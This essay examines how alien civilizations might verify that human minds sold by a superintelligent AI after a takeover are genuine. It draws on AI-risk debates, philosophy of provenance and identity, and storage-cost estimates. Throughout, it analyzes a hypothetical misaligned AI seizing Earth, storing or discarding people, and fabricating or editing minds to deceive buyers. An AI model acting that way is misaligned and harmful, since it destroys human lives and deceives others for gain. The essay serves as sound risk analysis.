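# How alien civilizations could verify that offered human minds are genuine originals

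## The proposed sale of stored humans to distant civilizations

Some writers on the risks of advanced AI think that a superintelligent AI that took over Earth might keep detailed records of human minds and, a very long time later, sell copies of them to alien civilizations. The idea comes up in arguments about whether such a takeover would kill everyone. None of these writers proposes it as a plan, and several who take it seriously think it would be a bad outcome. The sale would be odd because the buyer would be paying partly for the fact that the minds belonged to people who really lived, and only the seller was there when they did.

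A superintelligence is an AI that far outperforms the best humans. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes the conventional fear that such an AI would have motives alien to ours and take what it wants. An AI is misaligned if its values differ from those its makers intended. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says such an AI could end up pursuing goals "that no human being desires". A brain scan is a record of a brain's physical structure, detailed enough to reconstruct the mind from it. An emulation is a program that runs from such a record and thinks and behaves as the person did. People in this debate often use "upload" for either, but the difference matters because a scan can sit in storage for a billion years without anything happening in it.

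### How the sale would go

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would kill everyone, describe the whole sequence in a footnote on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The footnote is on a page titled *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, which mostly gives reasons not to expect an AI to keep people around. They call this exception the most plausible story they know of in which humanity gets to keep living.

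The proposed sale would follow an AI takeover. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power by means other than deals with humans that they then largely honour. The AI that later offers the humans for sale (the seller) would therefore control every archive, laboratory and freezer on the planet and could alter whatever is in them.

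The seller then records people. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine it preserving brains in amber, or noting in a digital file how everyone's atoms used to be arranged. It wouldn't need a strong motive to do this. Greenblatt guesses that keeping humans only as uploads might use about a trillionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach.

Next it sends out probes in all directions to harvest the energy of every star within reach. We can only guess how long it will travel before it meets anyone. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors*, a post arguing that even a misaligned superintelligence could have selfish reasons to spare its makers, draws on the economist Robin Hanson's "grabby aliens" model. In that model, fast-expanding civilizations are rare, and so young that the light of their expansion hasn't reached us. Others may emerge within hundreds of millions of years, so the records might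 have to last about as long as mammals have existed.

Contact comes when the seller and some alien civilization can first exchange messages or goods. In the footnote the aliens have a superintelligence of their own defending them, and the story needs that detail, since a seller that could just take the aliens' stars would have little reason to offer them anything. (Even against a weaker party, theft has its costs. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* models a misaligned AI that can rob humans at will, and argues that unrestrained robbery may not pay, because the victims flee or threaten to produce only enough to live on.)

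Some of these aliens want a copy of the record of Earth and pay for it with something the seller values. They run the humans for their own purposes, in a kind of zoo, where the inhabitants can debate whether everyone technically died. Yudkowsky and Soares don't consider this a happy possibility. Because the goods are data, the seller keeps the master file and can sell the same person again to the next civilization it meets.

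### Who expects it, and how strongly

The idea was already in circulation when *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) argued that an AI wholly indifferent to people would kill them anyway, to take the energy of the Sun and the biosphere and to stop humanity from building a rival. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that this skipped the real question, which was whether the AI would have even a faint preference about humans, for or against. Christiano put the gain from killing everyone at between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources, so little that such a preference would decide the matter. Faint preferences are common, and humanity would happily spend a trillionth of its resources, about $100 a year, on helping aliens or treating fictional characters well.

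Soares raised the idea of a sale; Christiano's argument didn't depend on one. Soares agreed that an AI might plausibly save people's brain-states and sell them to alien trading partners, but set the point aside, writing that people who ask why an AI would kill us aren't wondering whether some alien would pay to put us in a zoo. Later in the thread, Soares counted the idea among "galaxy-brained" reasons for hope. Another commenter asked why aliens would be more likely than the AI itself to want a human zoo, and answered that there are more aliens, so some might want one even if the average alien doesn't care. This is probably the best short argument that a buyer would exist, though it leaves open what the buyer would want people for.

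A year later, Soares defended the sale as more likely than other rescue schemes. He was responding to David Matolcsi's post *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), which discusses a family of such schemes dating back at least to a 2007 message by Rolf Nelson. In one of them, a civilization that survived its own AI runs many simulated worlds in which an AI is rewarded for sparing its makers. A real AI can't tell whether its own world is one of these simulations, so it spares its makers too in case it is. Related schemes use acausal trade, a bargain between parties who never communicate and who act on their predictions of each other.

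Soares's main objection to these schemes was that identification is hard. A distant benefactor has to work out which AI to pay and what that AI likes, and it has to distinguish the humanity that actually died from a vast number of plausible humanities that never did. If N bits of uncertainty remain, the benefactor spreads its payment across about 2^N candidates, and the real one gets about 1/2^N of it, or roughly a trillionth when N is 40.

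Soares imagined surviving humans asking each unaligned AI they met whether it had saved a copy of its progenitors, and offering it a star if it had. Some aliens will predictably make similar offers, which gives unaligned AIs an incentive to keep copies. Soares therefore expected "sale to local aliens" to dominate the more exotic schemes.

The possibility of such a sale did not make Soares more optimistic. Soares thought some buyers might give people the kind of epilogue they would wish for, but many others would probably buy them for alien reasons. Asked what a person should anticipate after an intelligence explosion, Soares mostly recommended oblivion, and gave a brain-state sold to aliens as an example of the weird alternatives. Soares considered "The AI kills us all" a fair description even if the AI saved humanity to disk.

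Greenblatt is more hopeful. His 2025 notes list trade with aliens among the reasons an AI might keep people alive, along with acausal deals, simulations and slight kindness of its own. Greenblatt thought it about 85% likely that an AI that had taken over would have at least a small motive of this kind, and guessed in the comments that trade accounted for perhaps 60% of that and kindness for the rest. He still expected about half of all living people to die after a takeover, and put the chance of extinction at one in four.

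Soares replied on Twitter that a better-than-even chance of backups being sold to aliens seemed too high for an outcome that looked "somewhat specific and narrow". Most versions of this outcome would also involve a step that most people would call death. It is unclear whether a person survives if aliens buy several copies, if the first copy starts running billions of years from now, or if the buyers distort the mind before they restore it.

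Greenblatt and Soares are partly discussing different scenarios. Greenblatt counts compensation from anyone, by any route, and mostly has in mind living people housed in shelters while the AI's industry wrecks the planet. Soares is discussing people stored as files. They also define death differently, since Greenblatt counts an upload made without consent as death only if the person would still object after thinking it over. Both men's numbers are personal judgments, and Greenblatt calls the notes "pretty low-effort".

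Whether the AI keeps living people or files does affect the sale, however. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes argued that files are better to sell, because the seller can offer them to the widest range of buyers, including collectors and the merely curious as well as altruists, and can rebuild a solar system later for a customer who wants one. Greenblatt answered that keeping people alive would be hardly more of a burden, because most of the burden either way is the short delay while the AI rounds everyone up. If the commenter is right, the typical buyer gets only a file and the seller's word for where it came from, rather than meeting a human population with a planet and a history.

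### The missing question of proof

In all these exchanges, the sale goes through once the two sides have met. Soares's visiting humans ask the AI whether it saved a copy, and if it says yes, they give it a star. But an AI that saved nothing would have the same reason to say yes. A superintelligence that has read everything people ever wrote could presumably invent people too, with childhoods, regrets and opinions about each other. A seller that never scanned anyone, or that scanned a few thousand people and has orders for a billion, would have an obvious motive to sell invented people, whether or not inventing them takes fewer resources than storing real ones.

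Fakes come up in the discussion as something that might satisfy the AI itself. Soares said in 2023 that an AI which cared a little about something like humans might well build an "optimized" facsimile of humanity and keep that. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes suggested that a fake that takes few resources to make could probably satisfy a preference for having humans around, much as a plush toy can stand in for a pet. Neither remark is about an AI selling a facsimile to a buyer as genuine.

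*Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* gets closest to the problem. It argues that an AI might keep humanity alive and well to signal to aliens that it can restrain itself and is safe to deal with. The author reports a friend's objection that the AI might merely have rigged people "to smile for the cameras". If the evidence is hard to check and easy to fake, the AI may find it easier to kill everyone and fabricate it. Other AIs may foresee this and not ask for evidence at all, which would make the signal worthless even to an AI that did spare its makers. The author admits to having no strong response and leaves open whether distant parties could ever credibly observe how an AI treats its creators.

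The post discusses proof that living humans are faring well, which an alien inspector could at least in principle check by travelling to Earth and continuing to observe them. The buyer of a stored mind wants to know whether the record came from a particular person's brain on a particular planet, possibly hundreds of millions of years ago, and nobody can go back to observe that.

According to the post, an AI that really has preserved its makers will want to make this as plain as possible, and so may welcome observers or build durable records. An honest seller of scans would want the same, but a dishonest one has just as much reason to build impressive records. A buyer therefore needs evidence that an honest seller can produce and a liar can't, or can produce only by using a ruinous amount of resources.

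The buyer would have grounds for suspicion before the bargaining began. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes that humanity, while it still controls its radio transmitters, should tell any listening civilization that later signals from Earth may come from a hostile AI. Humanity should also advise that civilization never to execute or build anything based on those signals, because the signal itself might be a weapon. An emulation sent by the seller is code from that source, so a civilization that followed the advice strictly could never run what it had bought.

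None of these texts works out how a buyer could tell real minds from invented ones. The seller has sole custody of Earth between takeover and contact, so it has controlled every scan, fossil, archive and eyewitness it offers, and it gets paid if the buyer believes its story. Soares raised a related identification problem against distant benefactors, who would have to guess whom to pay. An alien neighbour needn't guess that, but it still has to distinguish the real humanity from all the plausible alternatives, which the seller can fabricate to order.

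Some buyers won't care whether the minds are genuine originals; a zoo, for example, may accept anything that behaves like a human. Buyers who do care must first decide what the seller has to prove, since "a real human" could mean several things when the minds are sold as copies of files. They must then find evidence that could prove it even though the seller has been holding that evidence. If the evidence is insufficient, they must decide how much, if anything, to pay for minds of unproven origin.

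## What makes a stored mind a genuine original

A stored mind is an original if an unbroken causal chain, carrying information at every step, connects it to a person who lived on Earth. If a seller offers a humanlike mind as an original and no such chain exists, the mind is a fabrication. "Carrying information" means that differences in the person would have led to matching differences in the file. For example, if the seller scans a woman who grew up with a brother, her file contains memories of him that it would lack if she had been an only child. A fabrication may contain equally vivid memories of a brother, but only because the seller wrote them in, and no change in anyone's childhood would have removed them.

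The chain can be very long. A scanner reads a brain, a computer writes the result into a durable crystal, and a machine near another star copies it onto fresh crystal every million years. None of the person's atoms remain by the time a buyer appears, but that doesn't matter as long as each step passed the pattern on. Proving that a mind is an original means proving that its provenance, the history of where it came from and whose hands it passed through, includes such a chain.

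### Why the file alone can't settle it

*Are digital images allographic?* (D'Cruz and Magnus, 2014) describes three imaginary digital images that happen to match pixel for pixel. Someone in Canada doodles grey splodges in a drawing program. A computer in China generates an image at random. A tourist in San Francisco photographs the fog. The upper-left pixel is the same dull grey in all three files, but for different reasons. Only the photograph is a record of the fog, because slightly thinner fog would have made that pixel brighter in the photograph and left it unchanged in the other two images.

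The same can happen with minds, at least in principle. If a scan of a real person and a mind composed by the seller agree in every bit, any test that a buyer runs on the file alone gives the same result for both, however advanced the buyer is. A file's contents can still be evidence of its origin if scans and invented minds tend to differ in some way. But to know how they tend to differ, the buyer needs information from outside the file, about either real scans or the seller's methods.

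D'Cruz and Magnus defend the philosopher Nelson Goodman's distinction between two kinds of art. If a student paints a perfect copy of Edward Hopper's *Nighthawks* and offers it as a Hopper, it's a forgery. If she copies out a two-line poem by Ezra Pound, she has produced another instance of the poem. Goodman called painting "autographic", because "even the most exact duplication of it does not thereby count as genuine". He called poetry "allographic", because any correctly spelled copy is genuine. He accepted the odd consequence that a *Don Quixote* accidentally printed by a "mad computer" would still be *Don Quixote*.

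A mind stored in a file seems more like a poem than a painting, because anyone with the file can copy it perfectly. But philosophers disagree about whether a poem is defined by its words alone. Jerrold Levinson thinks a literary work also depends on who wrote it, so the same words from another source could be a different work. D'Cruz and Magnus address the disagreement with Joseph Moore's point that "the same work" can mean the same structure or the same provenance. If two comedians independently write the same one-line joke, they have produced one structure with two sources. Both the structure and the history exist, and the philosophers are arguing about which deserves our attention.

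A stored mind likewise has a structure and a history, and calling it "original" is a claim about its history. The closest comparison is probably the fog photograph. D'Cruz and Magnus admit that they don't entirely agree about digital photographs, which one can treat as patterns of light and dark or as essentially pictures *of* something. Someone who buys a brain scan because it came from a person is treating it as essentially a scan *of* that person.

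### Copies, accuracy and survival

Originals in the sense used here depend on provenance, not uniqueness, so there can be any number of them. Some of what Goodman calls the autographic arts also produce many genuine objects. There are numerous casts of Rodin's *The Thinker* and many prints of Dürer's woodcut *Four Horsemen*. Each print has to come from the original block, and an indistinguishable sheet made by other means is a forgery. *The Vanity of Small Differences*, a paper on the value of art, asks whether people who prefer an original to a copy care about its rarity or its causal history. It's hard to tell with paintings because the two nearly always go together, but with files they are completely independent.

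Provenance also differs from fidelity, which is how closely the stored mind matches the person. A blurry scan of a real person can have perfect provenance, while an invented mind that happened to match someone exactly would have none.

Confusing genuineness with personal identity, the question of whether whoever wakes up in the alien zoo is the person who lived on Earth, causes the most trouble. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) explores personal identity with an imaginary teletransporter. A scanner on Earth destroys a traveller's body while recording the state of every cell, and a machine on Mars builds an exact replica out of new matter. If survival requires enough of the same brain to continue, the traveller has died. If it requires psychological continuity (overlapping chains of memory, intention, character and so on), the answer depends on which causes of continuity count.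 Parfit distinguishes a narrow version that requires the normal cause, a wide version that allows any reliable cause, and a widest version that allows any cause. The replica is the traveller on the wide and widest versions, provided that nobody else is also psychologically continuous with the traveller.

A buyer can check provenance without settling any of this. Two aliens who disagree about whether the traveller survived can agree that the replica came from a scan of the traveller. The proviso that there be nobody else matters more for identity than for origin. If the seller sells a thousand copies of one woman, it's doubtful that all of them are her, but each is still an original because it came from her.

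In another of Parfit's cases, the scanner leaves the traveller alive on Earth, with a damaged heart and a few days to live. Parfit thinks the traveller should consider having a replica about as good as ordinary survival if the two lives overlap only briefly, but much less good if they overlap by forty years. An AI could well scan people long before they died. A file made when someone was thirty would be an original of that person at that age, but would contain nothing from the fifty years they might have lived afterwards.

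### The objection that only content matters

Parfit's own view seems to undermine the distinction. He argues that what should matter to us about our future is psychological continuity, however abnormal its cause: "It is the effect which matters." A cure from an unreliable treatment is just as good as one from a reliable treatment. He compares wanting to keep one's own brain when an exact replica is available to wanting to keep one's own wedding ring. He thinks it isn't irrational to care about this a little, but it would be irrational to care a great deal.

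One could argue that an alien buyer has no reason to pay more for a real mind, which had a childhood, than for an invented one if both would tell the same jokes and enjoy the same experiences.

For some buyers there is no good answer, and they shouldn't pay extra. But Parfit was asking what a person should care about in their own future, while a buyer is asking about someone else's past. In Parfit's teletransporter cases, there is also always a traveller whose state determines what comes out on Mars. His account of memory requires causation too. You have a "quasi-memory" of an experience only if you seem to remember it, someone really had it, and your apparent memory depends causally on it in the right kind of way.

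In the illustration, a woman named Jane receives copies of memory traces from Paul's brain. She has never been to Italy, but she now seems to remember lightning in Venice that forked and struck both a bell-tower and the funnel of a tug-boat. Paul remembers it too and has kept the newspaper that reported it. Jane can conclude that she knows what Paul saw that day, but only because she knows roughly how the memory got into her head. Without that knowledge, she would have a vivid picture of a storm and no reason to think it ever happened.

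A buyer who cares only about a mind's content, and not how the mind came to have it, may still need evidence about Earth's history. If the buyer wants a mind exactly like one that existed on Earth, it has to find out whether such a mind existed. It can do without that proof only if it doesn't care whether the content ever matched anyone's mind.

Davidson's *Knowing One's Own Mind* describes a replica with no causal connection to the original mind. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. His body dissolves, and by pure coincidence the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him. This "Swampman" walks home, seems to greet Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson claims that Swampman can't recognize the friends, because it never met them, and can't remember the house. He also argues that it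 doesn't mean anything by the word "house", because it never learned the word from any houses.

Many people find that last part hard to believe. *What really lives in the swamp?* gives the standard reply that a creature physically identical to Davidson would obviously see, plan and wonder. Davidson himself grants in a footnote that an accidental or artificial creature could think once it had had time to acquire a causal history. A buyer doesn't need to decide whether Swampman thinks, because even if he does, he has never met Davidson's friends. After a thousand years in an alien zoo, he would have many real memories, but only of his time there.

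The seller's inventions would differ somewhat from Swampman, though, because they would have a loose causal link to Earth, much as a character in a novel does. A superintelligence that invents people would have learned about people from real ones, so a fabricated mind's idea of a house would come, through the seller, from actual houses and the people who talked about them. The causal chain that makes a stored mind an original therefore has to start with a particular person and carry what was particular to that person.

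### Hard cases

The thousandth bit-perfect copy of a scan is an original, because its content traces back through the earlier copies to the brain. If copying introduces errors, fidelity gradually declines, but a copy without errors is as good a record as the first.

A damaged scan is harder to classify. Suppose radiation has destroyed 5% of the file and the seller has filled the gap with guesswork. The surviving 95% has the same provenance as before, but the status of the rest depends on how the seller guessed. Parts inferred from the intact data around them still carry some information about the person, while parts filled in from an average human carry information only about humans in general. It also matters which 5% is missing, since the same amount of damage could blur the whole mind slightly or erase the person's memory of a marriage. An honest description of such a mind would therefore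 map where each part came from instead of just giving the percentage that survived.

Suppose the seller has only a person's genome and a box of letters. A causal chain still connects the original person to the rebuilt one, but it carries very little information. A human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which fit in under a gigabyte. A brain has about 100 trillion connections, so recording even one bit per connection would take more than ten thousand times as much space. The letters help with the episodes they describe, but the rebuilt person's "memories" of those episodes would come from reading about them. Parfit describes a similar case, in which a climber is knocked unconscious in a fall and later seems to remember a companion's shout, but only because the companion described it afterwards. Parfit denies that this is a real memory. A seller who offers such a reconstruction as a scan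 is offering a fabrication.

A mind stops being an original somewhere between 5% guesswork and nearly total guesswork, but there may be no fact about exactly where. Parfit makes this point about clubs. Suppose a club stops meeting, and years later some of its members start one with the same name and rules. If the old rules don't cover the case, there may be no answer to whether it is the same club, and someone who knows everything the members did isn't missing anything. Likewise, a buyer who knows which parts of a mind came from the person and which came from the seller knows all there is to know about whether it is an original, and can call it one or not, as seems convenient.

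An edited memory involves less guesswork but is more worrying. Suppose the seller takes an excellent scan and fabricates one afternoon, perhaps the one on which the person saw what the seller did during the takeover. Nearly all of the mind is still original, and far less of it is affected than if radiation had destroyed 5%. But the seller chose that afternoon to mislead the buyer, whereas radiation damage doesn't depend on what a memory contains.

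An invented mind that happens to match a real person is a fabrication, like Swampman, but such a match is so unlikely that buyers can ignore the possibility. If people differ in just 1,000 independent yes-or-no details, each equally likely to go either way, a randomly invented mind has a 1 in 2^1000 chance, or roughly 1 in 10^301, of matching a particular person on all of them. With 100 billion real people to match and 10^20 invented minds, the chance of any match is about 1 in 10^270. So if a buyer learns a thousand such details about a real person and finds them all in the file, information about that person must have reached the file. The seller could have got it from a scan or by reading the person's diary.

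Finally, suppose that the seller runs two scanned people in a simulation and they have a daughter. The parents are originals, but the daughter isn't, because she never lived on Earth and there was no earlier person for her to be a record of. The seller could truthfully offer her as a human descendant with a real history, and some buyers might want her as much as they want her parents. She becomes a fabrication only if the seller offers her as someone from Earth. A seller with two real scans could raise any number of descendants to sell, and proof of the parents' origin wouldn't make the descendants originals.

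### Why the buyer can't just ask

Running a stored mind and asking where it comes from would not show whether it is an original, because an original and a well-made fabrication would both sincerely say that they remember Earth.

Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921) that everything that makes up a memory is happening now. It is therefore logically possible that the world sprang into being five minutes ago, with a population that "remembered" a wholly unreal past, and nothing that happens now or later could disprove it. Russell thought we trust some memories because they come with a feeling of familiarity, and place them in time partly by a feeling of "pastness". These feelings also occur in the present, so a seller that can write a memory can presumably write the feelings that go with it. Russell also compared people to gramophones, which could tell us about their past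 if given suitable records.

Russell didn't mean the hypothesis seriously, and called it "logically tenable, but uninteresting". That seems right for an ordinary person, who has no reason to suspect that someone made the world recently. But a buyer of stored minds has reason to suspect that a mind was made recently, because the seller has a motive to invent people.

A mind's memories are useful as evidence only when the buyer can compare them with something the seller didn't write, as Jane could when Paul produced the newspaper. Lie detection doesn't help, because a fabricated mind isn't lying when it reports its false memories. Agreement among a million minds from the same seller doesn't help either, since one author can keep a million stories consistent. Real people in the files would have no better way to prove they were genuine, and if they learned about the seller's other products, they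 might reasonably wonder whether they were real themselves.

### Do people care about origins?

In *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008), the psychologists Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom tested whether young children would rather have an original object or a perfect duplicate. They told the children that a machine could copy any object. The machine was a conjurer's cabinet, and an accomplice behind a screen slipped in a matching item, according to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*. The children showed no preference for the duplicate of an ordinary toy. When the object was one they slept with every night, a quarter of them refused to let the machine copy it, and most of those who agreed wanted the original back. In a second study, children often valued an object more than an identical copy if it had belonged to Queen Elizabeth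 II, but not if it was valuable for another reason.

A later experiment, reported in *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, is closer to the case of minds. Five- and six-year-olds watched a machine apparently duplicate a live hamster. They thought that the second hamster had more of the first's physical properties than of its memories. They also thought that memories were less likely to carry over than events captured by a digital camera, and they were even more doubtful about the memories when the first hamster had been given a name. These children might be sceptical of brain scans, since they doubted that a copy would have the original's memories at all.

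The main research with adults is on art. Newman and Bloom's *Art and authenticity* (2012) reports five experiments in which people read about someone duplicating an original object, such as a painting or a piece of furniture. The experiments tested two explanations for why the original is worth more: that it is the product of a unique creative act, and that the artist physically touched it. The British Psychological Society reported that both seem to play a part. Pacific Standard's *Why Original Artworks Move Us More Than Reproductions* describes later work by Newman and colleagues, in which people were more likely to deny that a duplicate was the same painting if the artist had painted the original himself, and some mentioned the artist's soul.

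The explanation is in dispute. *The Mind in the Object* reports studies in which the effect appeared for symbolic objects but not for functional or merely aesthetic ones, and argues that uniqueness, scarcity, touch and creative performance can't account for it. The dispute matters for stored minds because an explanation based on touch would hardly apply to copied files. If people value originals mainly because of who touched them, they may care much less about the origin of data.

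All of this evidence is about humans. Newman stresses that the results concern how people think about the value of originals and don't establish what really makes them valuable. We can infer even less from them about aliens. But they do show that at least one intelligent species cares about the history of things it can't tell apart, so an alien species might too.

### What different buyers need to know

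Buyers who care about origin don't all need the same proof. A rescuer, for example, wants to help people who lived on Earth and lost their lives or their planet. The rescuer has to know that each mind came from a particular person and preserves enough of that person for the help to benefit them. A mind reconstructed from letters would probably fail the second requirement. An invented person might be just as pleasant to help, but the rescuer could create one at home without paying the seller.

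A scientist might want to know how human brains worked, or what happened on Earth before the takeover. Neither purpose requires that anyone survive as a file, so a badly damaged scan with its gaps marked could be more useful than one with the gaps smoothly filled in. The scientist mostly needs to know that nobody has edited the data, and how the seller chose whom to scan. If the seller had kept only people who liked it, even a thousand genuine scans would give a very misleading picture of humanity.

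A collector may care only about a mind's origin and be happy with one that never runs. But many collectors also want something rare, so they need to know how many copies exist, which no scan can show. Even if the seller gives a truthful count on the day of the sale, they could make another copy the next day.

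## Whether faking human minds is cheaper than keeping real ones

Buyers have reason to suspect fraud if inventing people takes fewer resources than storing them. Which takes fewer depends on how good the fakes have to be.

The easiest fake is a generic mind, which is humanlike but resembles nobody in particular. It may remember a hometown, a job and an uncle that never existed. A fitted mind is harder to make because it has to match Earth's real history. For example, it must remember its school closing in the right year, and the files of other people from its street must mention it in the right places. An altered copy starts as a scan of a real person, such as a dentist in Lisbon. The seller changes the name, face and childhood in the scan and offers the result as the dentist's neighbour.

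*Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) proposes ways to test AI copies of people's personalities. It distinguishes between behaving like a human and behaving like one particular human. A fictional character can pass a test for humanlike behavior. A generic mind therefore fools any buyer who checks only for humanity, and the seller needs better fakes only if buyers check for more.

### What it costs to keep originals

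Greenblatt's guess of a trillionth of the AI's eventual resources was for uploads alone. His *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping people physically alive, or even preserving Earth, would reduce those resources by less than a billionth. Most of that loss comes from delay, since even if sparing people slows the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, some distant galaxies recede out of reach in that time.

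A commenter objected that a small share of the universe is still an enormous amount. If preserving Earth means giving up one galaxy in a billion, the AI loses a hundred billion stars. An AI that only slightly likes having people around might take the galaxy every time, just as a shopper who much prefers peaches to apples may never buy an apple. Greenblatt replied that by caring slightly he meant being willing to give up that share.

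A seller that only wants to profit has to consider the absolute cost of keeping people. On the commenter's figures, a trillionth of everything is a hundred million stars. Soares imagined travellers offering only one star for a saved copy of humanity, so the seller would have to expect a great many buyers or find a much cheaper way to keep people.

Storage takes up very little room. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the data sizes for current connectomics, the mapping of every connection in a brain. The largest piece of human brain anyone has imaged in enough detail for this is about one cubic millimetre, and the images fill 1.4 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Images of a whole brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a million petabytes). Existing methods can compress such images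 128-fold without spoiling the reconstruction, and the smallest estimate for a finished human connectome is around one petabyte. The table below multiplies these sizes by eight billion, and its last column compares the totals with the roughly 16 zettabytes of digital storage that existed worldwide in 2025.

| What the seller stores | Per brain | Eight billion brains | Multiple of world storage |
|---|---|---|---|
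| Connectome, lowest estimate | 1 petabyte | 8 × 10^24 bytes | 500 |
| Images, compressed 128-fold | about 19 exabytes | 1.5 × 10^29 bytes | 9 million |
| Raw images | about 2.4 zettabytes | 1.9 × 10^31 bytes | 1.2 billion |

All the world's storage today would hold raw images of only six or seven people, but a superintelligence could store data more densely. If it wrote one bit per million atoms in diamond, which is far from the physical limit, raw images of everyone alive would fit in a little under one cubic kilometre. A thousand complete backups would make an asteroid about 12 kilometres across. Zanichelli and colleagues stress that nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. If the seller also had to image thirty kinds of molecule, it would need roughly thirty times the space, still a negligible part of a solar system.

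Scanning a brain is much harder than storing the data, at least for humans. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* reports a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, for mapping a single mouse brain. Imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. People would then have to correct the computer's tracing of the neurons, which would cost another $7–21 billion. A human brain is more than a thousand times larger. However, an AI could take over this correction work. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a recent AI system that reportedly speeds it up 84-fold.

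The seller also doesn't need to scan anyone right away. It could chemically fix or freeze the brains and scan them when it has machines to spare. All eight billion would fit in a cube about 210 metres on a side. Its only urgent task is to collect people and preserve their brains before its factories destroy them. If that takes days instead of a month, the cost could fall well below Greenblatt's estimate, a possibility he calls plausible.

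### What it costs to invent people

In *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many operations it would take to simulate the entire mental history of humankind. He multiplied 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds per year, and 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second for each brain, and gave the result as roughly 10^33 to 10^36 operations. The product is actually 1.5 × 10^34 to 1.5 × 10^37, about fifteen times as much.

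The slip does not affect Bostrom's argument. He cites an estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10^42 operations per second, so it could simulate every human life so far in at most 15 microseconds. That time may be far too low, since Zanichelli and colleagues quote estimates for emulating one brain that go as high as 10^30 operations per second. At that rate the computer would need nearly five years, which is still not a great burden for an owner of many star systems.

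Simulating the minds' surroundings needn't add much computation. Bostrom notes that a simulator could leave out the inside of the Earth, represent distant stars crudely, and fill in microscopic detail only when somebody looks. If anyone noticed a mistake, the simulator could edit their brain or rewind a few seconds and try again. It could also skip parts of a life and replace them with false memories, which would further reduce the computation needed for generic minds.

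We can roughly compare faking minds with keeping real ones by energy use. This comparison assumes that copying a bit and performing an operation each take a million times the theoretical minimum energy for erasing one bit at room temperature. If the seller recopies the raw images of eight billion people once every million years for 500 million years, it uses as much energy as the Sun emits in about 0.6 microseconds. Simulating eight billion lives of thirty years each takes as much as the Sun emits in 0.005 to 5 microseconds, using Bostrom's range for the brain's computing speed.

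These figures are too rough to show whether faking minds is cheaper than keeping real ones, but they show that neither would noticeably affect a seller's budget. A seller therefore wouldn't make fakes just to save on storage. Fakes can save it a lot only at the start, by letting it skip collecting people.

### Fakes can wait

The seller must save original minds at the takeover, when its time and materials are most valuable and it doesn't know whether anyone will ever buy the minds. It must then guard them for perhaps hundreds of millions of years. But it can wait to make a fake until a buyer appears, by which time it may have a galaxy's worth of computers and know exactly what the buyer wants.

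Suppose a seller has a 1% chance of ever meeting a buyer. The seller must pay to preserve an original either way, but pays to make a fake only if a buyer appears. Making a fake could therefore cost a hundred times as much as preserving an original and still be no more expensive on average.

The gap is even wider for an AI that cares much more about the present than the future. Greenblatt lists such impatience among the reasons a slight wish to keep humans might not be enough, because an impatient AI could see even a month's delay as a large loss. He also mentions a race between several AIs, in which one that stopped to save people might fall behind.

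On the other hand, discarding people is irreversible, while a seller that keeps them can still make fakes later. If buyers turn out to have good tests, a seller with only fakes won't be able to sell them. A seller that can't predict the tests therefore has a reason to keep some real people, but it may well keep only a few thousand and plan to invent the rest if anyone asks for them. Buyers who verified that some of the minds were originals would then learn little about the others.

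### A fitted mind needs records of Earth

The seller can make a fitted mind later, but at the takeover it has to record the facts that the mind must fit, such as who lived on which street, who married whom and what the weather was like at the wedding. Otherwise those facts are lost along with the people. So a seller that wants to make good fakes has to preserve a detailed record of Earth anyway, and it arguably saves little by discarding the people.

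Faking human minds would save almost all of the storage space that real ones need, but a seller would barely notice the saving. All of humanity's digital records could fit in 16 zettabytes, less than a billionth of the space that raw images of everyone's brains would take up. A seller that kept the archives and discarded the people would save one cubic kilometre of diamond storage and lose the only goods that can pass every test. The only substantial saving is time during the takeover, because copying data centres is presumably quicker than rounding up eight billion people.

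The archives also leave out most of what people know, such as what most kitchens smelled like or which of two brothers broke the window in 1987. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If you ask it about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make up something plausible. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there wasn't one.

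People's brains hold the richest record of their private lives. If the seller scans those brains to get the details right, it already has originals to sell. It might still make fakes, perhaps because it scanned too few people to fill its orders or because it would rather not sell witnesses to the takeover. It could also scan one person in a thousand, which would give it eight million originals, and then invent their friends and relatives from the originals' memories.

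How much of this effort the seller needs to make depends on what the buyer can check. If nobody outside the seller's control knows anything about Earth's streets, the seller's version of them has to be consistent but not accurate.

### How well today's AI imitates particular people

People already make crude fitted minds, called digital twins, by giving a language model some records of a person and asking it to answer as that person would. Tests of these twins measure what current AI can do with a fairly small file, so we can't infer much from them about the limits of a superintelligence.

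Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built digital twins of people from their answers to more than 500 questions. They gave the people and their twins new questions in 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the twins scored 0.748. A model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The twins were also poor at predicting which people would give higher answers than others, with an average correlation of only 0.20 between twins and people.

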